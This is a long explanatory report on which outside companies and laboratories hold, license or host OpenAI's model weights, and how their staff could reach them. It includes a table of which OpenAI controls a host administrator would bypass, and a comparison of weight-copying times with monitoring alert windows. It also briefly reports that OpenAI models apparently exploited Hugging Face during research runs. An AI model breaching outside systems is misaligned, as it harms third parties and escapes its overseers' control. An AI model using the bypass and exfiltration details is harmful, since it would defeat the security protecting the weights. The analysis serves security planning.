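# Outside organizations that hold or host OpenAI's model weights

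## What model weights are and the ways an outsider can have them

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT family of AI models. Each model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, which OpenAI stores in computer files. Anyone with the files, compatible software and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI does much of its computing on rented machines, so copies of these files are in buildings owned by other companies and, in at least one case, by the US government.

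Microsoft holds a license to OpenAI's models and runs Azure, a cloud business that rents out computers over a network. Amazon runs a competing cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and sells access to several developers' models through a service called Bedrock. Google also runs a cloud and develops Gemini, a direct rival to OpenAI's models. Oracle rents cloud computers to OpenAI. Several other companies build or run data centers for Stargate, OpenAI's program of new computing sites. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, has a supercomputer that it shares with two sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

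### The file

During training, software runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. After that, the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Running a trained model is called inference. The software converts a user's question into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights in a long series of steps, and calculates a score for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

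Doing that arithmetic requires no contact with the company that trained the model. For example, OpenAI gives away two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone may download, alter and pass on under a permissive license. According to OpenAI's help page, they run on whatever infrastructure the user controls, and OpenAI receives none of the data. A variant of the larger one has 117 billion parameters, which here means weights, and OpenAI designed it to fit on a single high-end chip. People call such models open-weight. This report is about the closed weights behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services, which OpenAI does not publish. It leaves out the open-weight models because anyone may have them, so it makes no difference which companies store them.

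To run a closed model, someone who has its weights also needs its architecture (the plan for how the weights fit together), working inference code and hardware. OpenAI listed architecture, weights and inference code as separate items when it described its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centers. The need for hardware is a serious obstacle for a lone thief but not for a cloud company, which already has the chips.

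*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, contrasted model weights with know-how, which AI companies also want to keep secret. Know-how spreads across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories, while weights are a discrete digital object that an owner can isolate. So it should be possible to list the machines that hold them, though the list may be long. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* reported that earlier RAND work had found at least five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation at a customer's site.

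OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains why model weights can't simply be locked away offline. They are useful almost only while a connected machine is running them, and the machine has to decrypt them first. By contrast, the keys at the root of the internet's certificate system and the "cold wallets" in which people store cryptocurrency can stay offline permanently. The post concludes that an attacker who compromises the infrastructure that makes the weights available can probably steal them.

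### A copy and an API

Most people who use an OpenAI model have no access to its weights. They type into ChatGPT, or their software sends a request to OpenAI's API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request something from another. A machine that has the weights performs the inference and sends back only the answer. OpenAI can monitor this traffic, refuse some requests, and cut off a customer.

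According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. Some customers get approval to have their content left out of the logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems still check these customers' traffic and can send the company a narrow signal about the type of misuse. OpenAI may act on that signal without reading the content. It also reserves the right to withdraw the exemption from particular customers for particular models. OpenAI therefore logs less than the 30-day rule suggests for some of the customers with the most sensitive work, but it still has some view of what they do.

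Refusals are a less reliable safeguard, and for them the difference between having a copy of the weights and using an API is one of degree. Developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests, but users find wordings that get around the training, and NTIA acknowledged that this happens with closed models too. Someone with the weights can go further and retrain the model on new examples until it stops refusing, at a small fraction of what the original training cost.

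OpenAI says it may terminate or limit access for users who break its rules. A developer has no such option once someone else holds its weights. NTIA made this point about published weights, which the developer can't recall or monitor and which people keep sharing even after a website removes them.

OpenAI loses less control when it delivers a copy to one customer under contract. The contract may require the customer to keep logs, restrict who uses the model, or delete the file on a set date, but these terms work only to the extent that the customer follows them. OpenAI could sue the customer for a breach, but it could not stop the customer's machine remotely unless somebody had built in a "kill switch". OpenAI's 2024 post mentions kill switches for data centers as a subject for research.

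### Four positions

An outside organization can be a license holder, a host, a service operator or the keeper of an on-site copy. One company can have several of these roles, and Microsoft has the first three. The roles are still worth separating because, in practice, an organization can have one without another.

A license holder has a contractual right to use the models, whether or not it keeps any weights. Microsoft (2025) described its rights as covering OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its Copilot assistant. An agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April lets OpenAI serve its products from any company's cloud. Microsoft can therefore have a right to use a model without holding the copy that OpenAI runs, for example when that copy is on Amazon's machines.

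A host owns or runs the computers on which OpenAI, its tenant, stores or runs weights. A host can have the weights without the right to use them, and Google was probably in that position. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication that follows Microsoft's business, reports that Google and OpenAI struck a deal in the summer of 2025 for OpenAI to run its services on Google's cloud. Services like ChatGPT consist largely of inference, so OpenAI's weights were very probably on Google's machines from some point after that. Renting out a computer does not ordinarily entitle the host to use what the tenant keeps on it, and Google had no OpenAI frontier models to sell in its own catalog. OpenAI announced only in October 2026 that they were coming to the catalog, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, described the offering as a private preview. By then, Google had probably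 been storing OpenAI's weights for a year or more.

A service operator is a cloud company that offers OpenAI models to its own customers from its own platform, and it has both the weights file and a right to run it. Amazon is the clearest example. OpenAI has announced that its leading models are generally available on AWS, and AWS's *OpenAI on Amazon Bedrock* advertises that AWS infrastructure hosts them. Customers still use an API and never see the weights, but the API belongs to Amazon, which gives Amazon some of the control. According to OpenAI's guide to the service, AWS does not share the content of requests or responses with OpenAI under Bedrock's default data retention setting or under the setting that retains no data. OpenAI therefore has no equivalent of its 30-day log for this traffic.

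An organization with an on-site copy keeps the weights on its own machines for its own use. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. In January 2025, the laboratory had described the agreement as one to "install" OpenAI's models on the machine, which suggests a local copy rather than a subscription. Because a classified network has no open route to the public internet, OpenAI's engineers cannot sign in remotely to read logs or withdraw the model, as they could with an ordinary customer.

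### Permission, ability and reach

These positions describe organizations, but whether a given person could take or misuse the weights depends on three further things. Legal permission is what a contract or statute allows. Technical ability is what a person's passwords, encryption keys and software privileges let them do. Physical reach is being able to touch the machine. A person may have any of these without the others.

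A product manager at Microsoft whose team builds on OpenAI's models may have no login to the storage that holds the weights, even though the license permits the team's work. An administrator of a cloud platform may have privileges that could open a tenant's machine but a contract that forbids doing so. A technician in a data center can pull a drive out of a rack but may then find that encryption has made it unreadable. OpenAI made the model that runs on Venado but cannot access the copy there without the laboratory's consent.

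In its 2024 post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI says that weights "must not be accessible by unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians", nor by attackers who misuse those workers' credentials or corrupt the workers themselves. OpenAI describes the measures in the post as still needing research, investment and commitment, so the post is not evidence that any host met this requirement in 2024. The word "unauthorized" also leaves open who grants authorization.

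A later OpenAI paper, its statement on security for OpenAI for Countries, a program of partnerships with national governments, partly answers that. OpenAI promises that no individual or entity will gain access without its direct approval. But an approval rule does not by itself determine what an administrator's privileges can open or which racks a technician walks past, so enforcing the promise depends on locks and monitoring.

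Security specialists use the word "insider" for a person whose job gives them access to a system, usually pictured as an employee of the company that owns the secret. On rented computers, a Microsoft engineer who maintains Azure or a technician at an Oracle site may also be an insider with respect to OpenAI's weights, although OpenAI did not hire that person and cannot dismiss them.

### Released and unreleased weights

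Weights are unreleased until OpenAI offers the model to customers. After that they count as released, even though the file stays private. NTIA and many others, by contrast, use "releasing weights" to mean publishing the file. Several laws and some of OpenAI's own documents protect only unreleased weights.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes the company's research systems on Azure, calls unreleased weights "paramount to protect" because they represent core intellectual property. By 2026, the risk of misuse had become a more pressing reason to protect them. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI imposed its strictest safeguards on all work with Astra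 and kept a significant number of training and testing jobs paused until they met the new standard. Anyone who stole Astra's weights that month could have had a model with critical hacking capabilities before any customer had access to it.

The danger continues after release, because a release can be partial. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and OpenAI's developer documentation has since listed GPT-6 Astra among the models in its API. To the extent that OpenAI withholds abilities with filters around a model, rather than by training them out of it, the weights file contains abilities that ordinary customers can't buy.

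It matters which kind of weights each organization has. A company that only resells OpenAI's models needs only released weights, while a host whose machines train new models will have unreleased ones, sometimes for months. OpenAI has described in some detail how it controls its own researchers' access to both kinds. But the engineers, administrators and technicians at Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, the other data-center companies and the national laboratories work for other employers. Which of these workers do OpenAI's security disclosures cover?

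## Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has broader rights to OpenAI's models than any other outside company whose terms are public. It has put about $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, partly in return for a license to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), a term that covers software, trade secrets and, in the two companies' usage, model weights. The companies have rewritten the terms several times and usually announce the result in a short summary. Their 2019 contract ran to 36 pages, while the October 2025 summary lists eleven changes and the April 2026 summary has five points. Outsiders therefore often have to work out what Microsoft may have from a few sentences that were written for the public rather than as legal terms.

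### The terms from 2019 to 2023

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. In exchange, it got a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows that phrase through the later announcements. The 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item in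 The Verge. GeekWire reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had built such a system.

In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. In practice, exclusivity stopped OpenAI from giving a third company the same license. OpenAI retained the right to commercialize its technology, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

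Microsoft invested again in 2021 and put in $10 billion in January 2023. Nadella testified that Microsoft had received OpenAI's "know-how" as well as the license, and had obtained the right to place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI. In future it may place one for every ten people OpenAI employs. Staff who work alongside OpenAI's researchers can learn methods that the weights files don't contain. Piedmont Exedra's account does not cover how many employees Microsoft has placed there or whether any of them can access the stored weights.

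The companies also added a financial condition to their definition of AGI. Under an agreement uncovered by The Information and summarized in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system also had to be capable of generating about $100 billion in returns for early investors. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit before 2029, so this condition postponed the date when Microsoft might lose access to new models. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That does not fit well with Nadella's testimony that Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI technology only in the 2025 restructuring.

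### The 2025 statements

In January 2025, Microsoft said that its contract with OpenAI ran through 2030 and allowed it to use OpenAI's IP in products like Copilot. Microsoft did not say whether the contract permitted other uses.

By the autumn, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft had held approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure since 2019, and a large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the conversion. Microsoft agreed in a deal that closed on October 28, 2025, and received a stake of roughly 27 percent and longer rights to OpenAI's technology.

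OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published nearly identical summaries of that deal. According to both, Microsoft's IP rights to OpenAI's "models and products" run through 2032. Its rights to research, which the companies define as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", last through 2030 or until a panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

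The companies' definition of research IP is difficult to follow. It includes, for example, "models intended for internal deployment or research only". The companies then write, "Beyond that, research IP does not include", and list model architecture, weights, inference code, finetuning code (software for training a finished model further on new examples), and IP related to data-center hardware and software. They state in the same sentence that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

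Excluding model weights and the other listed items from research IP helps Microsoft, because its rights to research IP expire first. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on the computing industry, found the two terms unclear and asked whether Microsoft keeps rights to both kinds of IP under different conditions. It does, under the published wording. The summary gives no separate date for the listed items, but they fit naturally under "models and products", which would give Microsoft rights to them through 2032.

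The items on the list are the ones Microsoft would need to run a model on its own chips and to retrain it. A company that reached OpenAI's models only through an API would have little use for rights to inference code. The drafters seem to have written the list for a partner that has the model files, or at least might need them.

### AGI, guardrails and compute thresholds

Under the 2025 deal, OpenAI still declares when it has reached AGI, but the panel must then verify the declaration. Some news reports wrongly said the deal took the decision away from OpenAI. Soon after the deal, The Decoder complained that the companies had not published criteria for the panel or indicated who would sit on it. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not repeat the definition.

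Under the October text, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its revenue share and its license to research, but not its license to models and products, which covers post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails". That was a large change from 2019, when the AGI limit was meant to keep such systems out of the commercial license.

The companies did not explain what the guardrails are or who judges whether they are appropriate. They might be filters on what Microsoft's products will answer, tests that a model must pass before Microsoft offers it to customers, or rules about which Microsoft employees may handle the weights. Only rules about handling the weights would affect who can access them, and nothing in the summary shows that the contract has any.

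The October deal also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI has been declared, its models are subject to "compute thresholds" (set amounts of computing). The summary gives no figure and does not explain what happens when a model reaches the threshold. The thresholds probably cap how much computing Microsoft may use to train a model that draws on OpenAI's IP. The companies described them as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so such a cap would not have limited Microsoft in 2025.

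The clause would also be pointless unless Microsoft could use OpenAI's IP to build its own models, not just put OpenAI's models into Copilot. Microsoft has since released its own models. It presented seven of them at its 2026 Build conference, and the most prominent, MAI-Thinking-1, was a reasoning model trained from scratch on licensed data without being refined with OpenAI's models, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. That rules out the most direct use of OpenAI's weights, but Microsoft's engineers may still have applied methods they had learned from OpenAI, which would also count as OpenAI's IP.

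### The end of exclusivity in April 2026

In the February 2026 statement, the companies still described Microsoft's license as exclusive. An amendment on April 27, 2026 made the license non-exclusive and let OpenAI serve all its products from any cloud. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's IP "for models and products" through 2032. According to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026), the amendment freed OpenAI to expand its work with Amazon and to sell through Google if the two could agree.

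The amendment allowed more companies to get rights to OpenAI's weights without visibly reducing the rights of Microsoft, which already had the most. A non-exclusive licensee can use the models in the same ways as an exclusive one, but can't object when another company gets a license. The table compares the published October terms with the April summary.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 summary |
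|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
| Rights to research | Through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI | Not mentioned |
| Weights, architecture, inference and finetuning code | Not research IP; Microsoft keeps its rights | Not mentioned |
| AGI panel | Verifies OpenAI's declaration | Not mentioned |
| Post-AGI models | Included, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Not mentioned |
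| Compute thresholds | Apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI | Not mentioned |
| Cloud for OpenAI's API | Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Revenue share | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying |

Parts of the AGI clause appear to have survived the April amendment, although several commentators concluded that the clause no longer applied. Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both rely on a phrase in the April summary, which says that payments from OpenAI to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". That phrase does separate the payments from AGI, but it applies only to the payments. The amendment also ended the exclusive license and Azure's hold on the API, both of which depended on AGI in October. It left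 in place the research license, which was to expire early if the panel verified AGI, and the compute thresholds, which apply only before a declaration of AGI. Unless the companies changed those terms without announcing it, the contract still needs a definition of AGI and a way to decide when OpenAI has reached it.

### A model that OpenAI never sells

If OpenAI trains a model to help its own researchers write code and has no plan to offer it to customers, does Microsoft have a right to the weights?

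Whether the October 2025 text gives Microsoft a right to the weights of OpenAI's internal models depends on the words "Beyond that". They can mean "apart from the internal models just mentioned". On that reading, all of an internal model is research IP, including its weights, and the list of exclusions covers only other models. Microsoft would then have a right to the weights through 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came earlier.

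"Beyond that" can also mean "in addition", though the first reading fits the text better. Under this second reading, weights are never research IP, whichever model they belong to, and Microsoft's right to this model's weights would probably last through 2032, whether or not AGI is achieved. The list supports this reading by making no exception for internal models. But the sentence before "Beyond that" would then add very little. Without a model's weights, architecture and inference code, what remains is a description of how OpenAI made it, which the definition of research IP already covered. Microsoft's copy lacks the comma after "Beyond that", but this does not favor either meaning.

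Under both readings, then, Microsoft had some right to the weights of an internal model in October 2025. If OpenAI builds AGI and keeps it for internal use, the panel's verification would end Microsoft's right to that model under the narrower reading, at least until OpenAI turned it into a product. Under the broader reading, Microsoft would still keep the right, subject to the undefined guardrails. Neither reading makes clear what Microsoft could do with the weights, such as whether it could put the model into a product or only study it.

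Microsoft's rights after April 2026 are less certain because the summary of the new deal doesn't mention research. The companies called the deal an amended agreement, and an amendment ordinarily leaves in place whatever it doesn't change. If this one did, the October analysis still holds. But Microsoft's research rights may have lapsed, leaving it with only the license "for models and products". Its rights to a model that OpenAI uses internally would then depend on what "models" means. In its everyday sense, the word covers such a model, and Microsoft would have rights to it through 2032. In October, however, the companies classed internal models as research, and if they kept to that usage, Microsoft would have no right to the model.

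The research rights probably survived. The April summary includes Microsoft's loss of exclusivity and what it gained in money. Losing access to OpenAI's confidential methods four years early would have been a concession of similar size, so the summary would probably have included that too. This is only an inference from the omission, and both companies might have had reasons to keep such a change quiet.

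Most unreleased weights are easier to classify. A model that OpenAI trains to sell, such as Astra in the summer of 2026, falls under "models and products" even in the months before customers can use it, because it is not "intended for internal deployment or research only". The published summaries don't limit Microsoft's rights to models that have already been released, so Microsoft may well have a right to such weights while OpenAI is still testing them.

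### Whether Microsoft has the files

A license to use model weights does not necessarily require the owner to hand over the file. Because weights are secret, a licensee needs either the file or access to a machine that runs it to make much use of the license. OpenAI could in principle have met Microsoft's needs for Copilot through an API. The companies' summaries from January 2025 onward contain no term that requires OpenAI to transfer a file or specifies when and in what form it would do so. In February 2026 they wrote that Microsoft had an "exclusive license and access to intellectual property", but "access" might mean possession of files or might only restate the legal right.

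The best evidence that OpenAI actually delivered a model to Microsoft is a text message from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In October 2020, after Musk had complained in public about Microsoft's license to GPT-3, Altman wrote to him privately, "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products." The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the message among the exhibits. Altman also stressed that OpenAI could still release its own work. He was trying to make the deal look modest, so he had no reason to invent a transfer that made it look bigger. A copy that Microsoft could use in its own products almost certainly included the weights.

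By November 2023, the arrangement apparently covered OpenAI's models generally. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, and for several days it seemed that most of the staff might leave for Microsoft. The New York Times' *How Microsoft’s Satya Nadella Kept the ‘Best Bromance in Tech’ Alive* (2023), citing three unnamed people familiar with the deal, reported that Microsoft's contracts gave it copies of the source code for OpenAI's key systems and of the weights. According to the article, Microsoft had negotiated these terms as a hedge because it did not control OpenAI, and it had been working with copies of the most advanced technology for more than a year. S. Somasegar, a former Microsoft executive, called the arrangement Microsoft's "core protection".

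Microsoft's statements that week were consistent with this but less specific. On the day of the firing, Microsoft (2023) published a statement by Nadella that it had "full access to everything we need to deliver on our innovation agenda". Nadella went further in an interview, On with Kara Swisher's *Satya Nadella on Hiring Sam Altman* (2023), saying "We have all the IP rights and all the capability" and that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft could serve the product and continue development by itself.

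Microsoft probably could not have kept serving the product without the weights, because training a replacement would have taken months. But Nadella was speaking to customers who feared that the service might collapse, so he had good reason to sound confident. He listed Microsoft's resources as people, computing power and data, then "everything". He also said Microsoft worked closely with OpenAI, for instance in tuning kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. Engineers can do much of that work knowing only the sizes and layout of the model's tables of numbers, so it doesn't prove that Microsoft had the real weights.

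Nadella's testimony at the 2026 trial confirmed why Microsoft wanted such terms. He said the company had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and had wanted to make sure of its access to the results, GeekWire reported. The testimony reported by GeekWire and Piedmont Exedra covers licenses, know-how and embedded staff, but does not list which models Microsoft has copies of.

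OpenAI has also described its dependence on Microsoft to investors as a commercial risk. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports* quotes a document OpenAI circulated in early 2026, which warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. An OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard legal risk factor. The quoted passage does not address what Microsoft's staff might do with the weights.

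There is good evidence that Microsoft received GPT-3 in 2020, and strong reporting that by 2023 it had a contractual right to copies of later models. The evidence that it received the models released since then is indirect but still fairly strong. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models from its own platform, and the October 2025 text describes it as "retaining" rights to weights and inference code, which suggests it already had them. None of the evidence concerns models that OpenAI kept for its own use, so for those the public record shows at most that Microsoft had a right to copies, not that it received any.

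Even if OpenAI never sent Microsoft a copy of such a model, the weights may be on Microsoft's machines, because OpenAI has done much of its research on Azure.

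## How weights on rented computers can be reached, and by whom

Microsoft owns the drive that stores a weights file on Azure, but that alone does not let its staff read the file. Several layers of equipment and software lie between a person and the weights. The host controls the lower layers, the tenant controls much of what runs on top, and the two share control of a few. Someone who controls a low layer can often bypass the checks above it.

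### From the building to the sign-in page

The lowest level of access is to the building and its hardware. The host or its landlord (Oracle leases the buildings at some of its sites) decides who can enter the site, open a rack or replace a failed drive. Encryption usually protects the data on a stolen drive, but a running machine is more exposed because its memory contains whatever the processors are working on.

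Firmware, the software built into a machine's parts, starts before any operating system. A typical server also contains a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets staff restart the machine, watch its screen or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processors are off. The host normally controls both the firmware and this controller. In its May 2024 post on secure infrastructure, OpenAI accepted that "computing infrastructure requires management and that management requires access", and asked for careful design of the networks that carry management traffic.

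On many rented machines the host also runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. The tenant can install what it likes on its virtual machine, but the hypervisor manages that machine's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that weights are normally readable in memory during inference. A sufficiently privileged party can therefore read them through the hypervisor, the host's operating system or physical access to the machine.

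Some tenants instead rent "bare metal", a whole machine without the host's hypervisor. The host then can't reach the weights through a hypervisor, but it still controls the building, the firmware and the management network. In its account of its research systems on Azure, OpenAI does not specify whether they run on bare metal or virtual machines.

Large files like weights are usually kept in a storage service separate from the rented computers. An Azure customer keeps files in a storage account, which has its own network address and access rules. The customer writes the rules, and the host runs the servers and software that apply them.

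Either the host or the tenant can control the encryption keys. If the host generates and keeps them, encryption protects the data against someone who steals a drive, but not against the host. The tenant can instead manage its own keys inside the host's key service and choose which accounts may use them, though the host's software still does the decrypting. The tenant can also encrypt the file before uploading it, with a key that the host never receives. The host then stores only encrypted data until a machine has to decrypt the weights to use them.

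The sign-in system determines who counts as an authorized user. The tenant creates and removes accounts, but the host often runs the service that checks each login and issues a token, which other services accept for a short time as proof of identity.

The host's engineers sometimes need to enter a customer's systems to repair a fault, and the host grants this access under its own procedures. Some hosts let the customer approve or refuse a request. Microsoft offers Azure customers this option through a feature called Customer Lockbox, which OpenAI's account does not mention.

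### A researcher's request in 2024

That account is the June 2024 post in which OpenAI described the Azure systems where it trained its leading models. The post lists controls and doesn't follow a single case, but a researcher who wanted to use some unreleased weights would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. The researcher connects through a virtual private network and signs in. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, checks the login for signs of risk and issues a token.
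2. In AccessManager, a permissions service that OpenAI built, the researcher looks for the storage that contains the weights. GPT-4 suggests specific roles that would grant access, so that people don't ask for broader ones than they need.
3. AccessManager passes the request to the approvers that OpenAI's policy sets for that resource. For weights, more than one person has to agree. The permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it.
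4. The researcher's program reads the file over a private link, a network route that avoids the public internet. Azure checks identity and permission before it hands over the data.
5. If the researcher tries to send the file elsewhere, the network blocks any internet destination that is not on OpenAI's list of permitted ones.

The program runs under Kubernetes, software that distributes work across many machines, and each job has limited privileges and network access. OpenAI also had detection tools, whose details it withheld, and hired a security consultancy to try to break in.

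These controls are meant to guard against a dishonest researcher or a thief with a researcher's password. No one can approve their own access, and an account stolen a month after access was granted may no longer have it. The post describes a design but gives no results from the break-in tests. OpenAI also wrote that exceptions are sometimes vital for research, provided that other safeguards compensate for them.

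### The same file from the host's side

The table shows how OpenAI's checks would apply to a Microsoft administrator with high privileges over the part of Azure where the weights are. Its entries are based on where each check sits in the system, not on any published test.

| OpenAI's check | What an administrator's action would trigger |
|---|---|
| AccessManager and its approvers | Nothing, because the administrator has no need to ask OpenAI for a role |
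| Sign-in to OpenAI's accounts | A record if the administrator uses an OpenAI identity; a Microsoft staff login would normally appear in Microsoft's own records |
| Permissions on the storage account | A check if the administrator uses the ordinary storage interface; probably nothing if the copy comes from the disks underneath or from a machine's memory |
| Private link | Nothing, because the administrator is already inside Azure |
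| List of permitted destinations | Nothing, if the copy travels over Microsoft's own internal network |
| OpenAI's undisclosed detection tools | Unknown |

The strictest rule for a researcher is the requirement for approval by several people. It would probably have no effect on a host's administrator, because the rule is part of OpenAI's own software and the administrator works at a level below that software.

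A Microsoft administrator might not have been able to take the weights unnoticed. A large cloud company has its own approvals, logs and alarms for its staff, and Microsoft's may be stricter than OpenAI's. These controls would be the main obstacle to such a theft, but OpenAI's post does not describe them. Encryption could also prevent it, because if OpenAI encrypted the weights itself and kept the keys away from Azure, the administrator could not read the weights from a copy of the disks. The post mentions key management services for credentials and other secrets, but not who runs those services or who holds the keys to the weights.

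### How long a copy takes

An alarm helps only if somebody can act on it before the copy is complete. OpenAI does not publish the size of its closed models, so the figures here are for an assumed model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Its weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes a little over 13 minutes on a connection of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second.

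Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has monitored its AI models with a system that offers a useful comparison, although it looks for misbehavior by models rather than administrators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. A response at that speed would come too late to stop the fast copy, which takes thirteen minutes, but well before the slow one finished.

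A tenant can therefore gain a lot by limiting how fast data leaves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, states that the company limits the rate of access through interfaces to unreleased model parameters. But a limit on OpenAI's interfaces would not slow an administrator who copies from the storage system underneath. Links inside data centers often run at 100 gigabits a second or more, and at 100 gigabits a second a terabyte would take 80 seconds to copy. Someone physically present may not need a network, since a terabyte fits on a portable drive.

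### What has changed since 2024

The Azure description is two and a half years old, and OpenAI said at the time that the features would evolve. Later publications update parts of it, but none of those discussed here describes the whole system again.

OpenAI's weights are no longer in one company's cloud. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team whose identity systems protect model weights "across multiple cloud environments". Each additional cloud has its own administrators, management network and support procedures. OpenAI can use AccessManager or a successor in all of them, but it can't standardize the layers beneath it.

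The rule requiring multiple approvers appears to still apply, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among the protections for unreleased weights, along with detailed logging and multi-factor authentication.

The limits on outgoing traffic needed more work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) implies that one or more of OpenAI's models exploited Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, in a security incident in the summer of 2026. It adds that Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Some research workloads could evidently reach the internet despite the 2024 policy of blocking outgoing traffic by default.

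OpenAI then began to isolate risky workloads so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, improved its collection of security logs and reduced the number of standing privileges, which leaves fewer OpenAI accounts worth stealing. These changes are all on the tenant's side, however, and would do little against an administrator with access beneath the tenant's software. To guard against such an administrator, the tenant needs a way to keep the weights unreadable even on a machine that somebody else controls.

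### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest scrambles a file in storage, and encryption in transit scrambles it while it moves over a network. Both are routine, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists them for unreleased weights. Neither protects the weights while the model is running, because processors can't compute with scrambled numbers fast enough to run a large model.

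Encryption in use, usually called confidential computing, is meant to close that gap. The hardware sets aside a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, which the host's software can't read. On Intel processors, this area is a whole virtual machine whose memory is encrypted by the processor with keys that the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, extends the protection to its GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic.

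OpenAI could use this to run a model on a host's machine. It would upload the weights in encrypted form and keep the key. When the protected virtual machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software inside it and signs the result, a step called attestation. The signature traces back to a key from the chip's manufacturer, so the host can't simply forge one.

OpenAI's key server has to be outside the host's control for the scheme to work. It compares the fingerprints from the processor and the GPU with the ones it expects and, if they match, releases the key only to that protected machine. NVIDIA describes the same sequence in its design for running leading models on machines that their developer doesn't trust. The weights then travel to the GPU over an encrypted connection, and the GPU processes them unencrypted inside the protected area. An administrator who inspects the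 server's main memory sees only encrypted data.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the equivalent technology from the chipmaker AMD, explains that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. If OpenAI's inference program has a flaw that leaks weights, the hardware will still protect the flawed program. Confidential computing also doesn't stop an OpenAI employee who has permission to take the file.

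### The state of the hardware and its cost

In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it hoped weights could stay encrypted until they were on the GPU, and that only authorized parties' GPUs could decrypt them. The first GPUs with features for this were just reaching the market, and OpenAI wrote that their success was "far from given".

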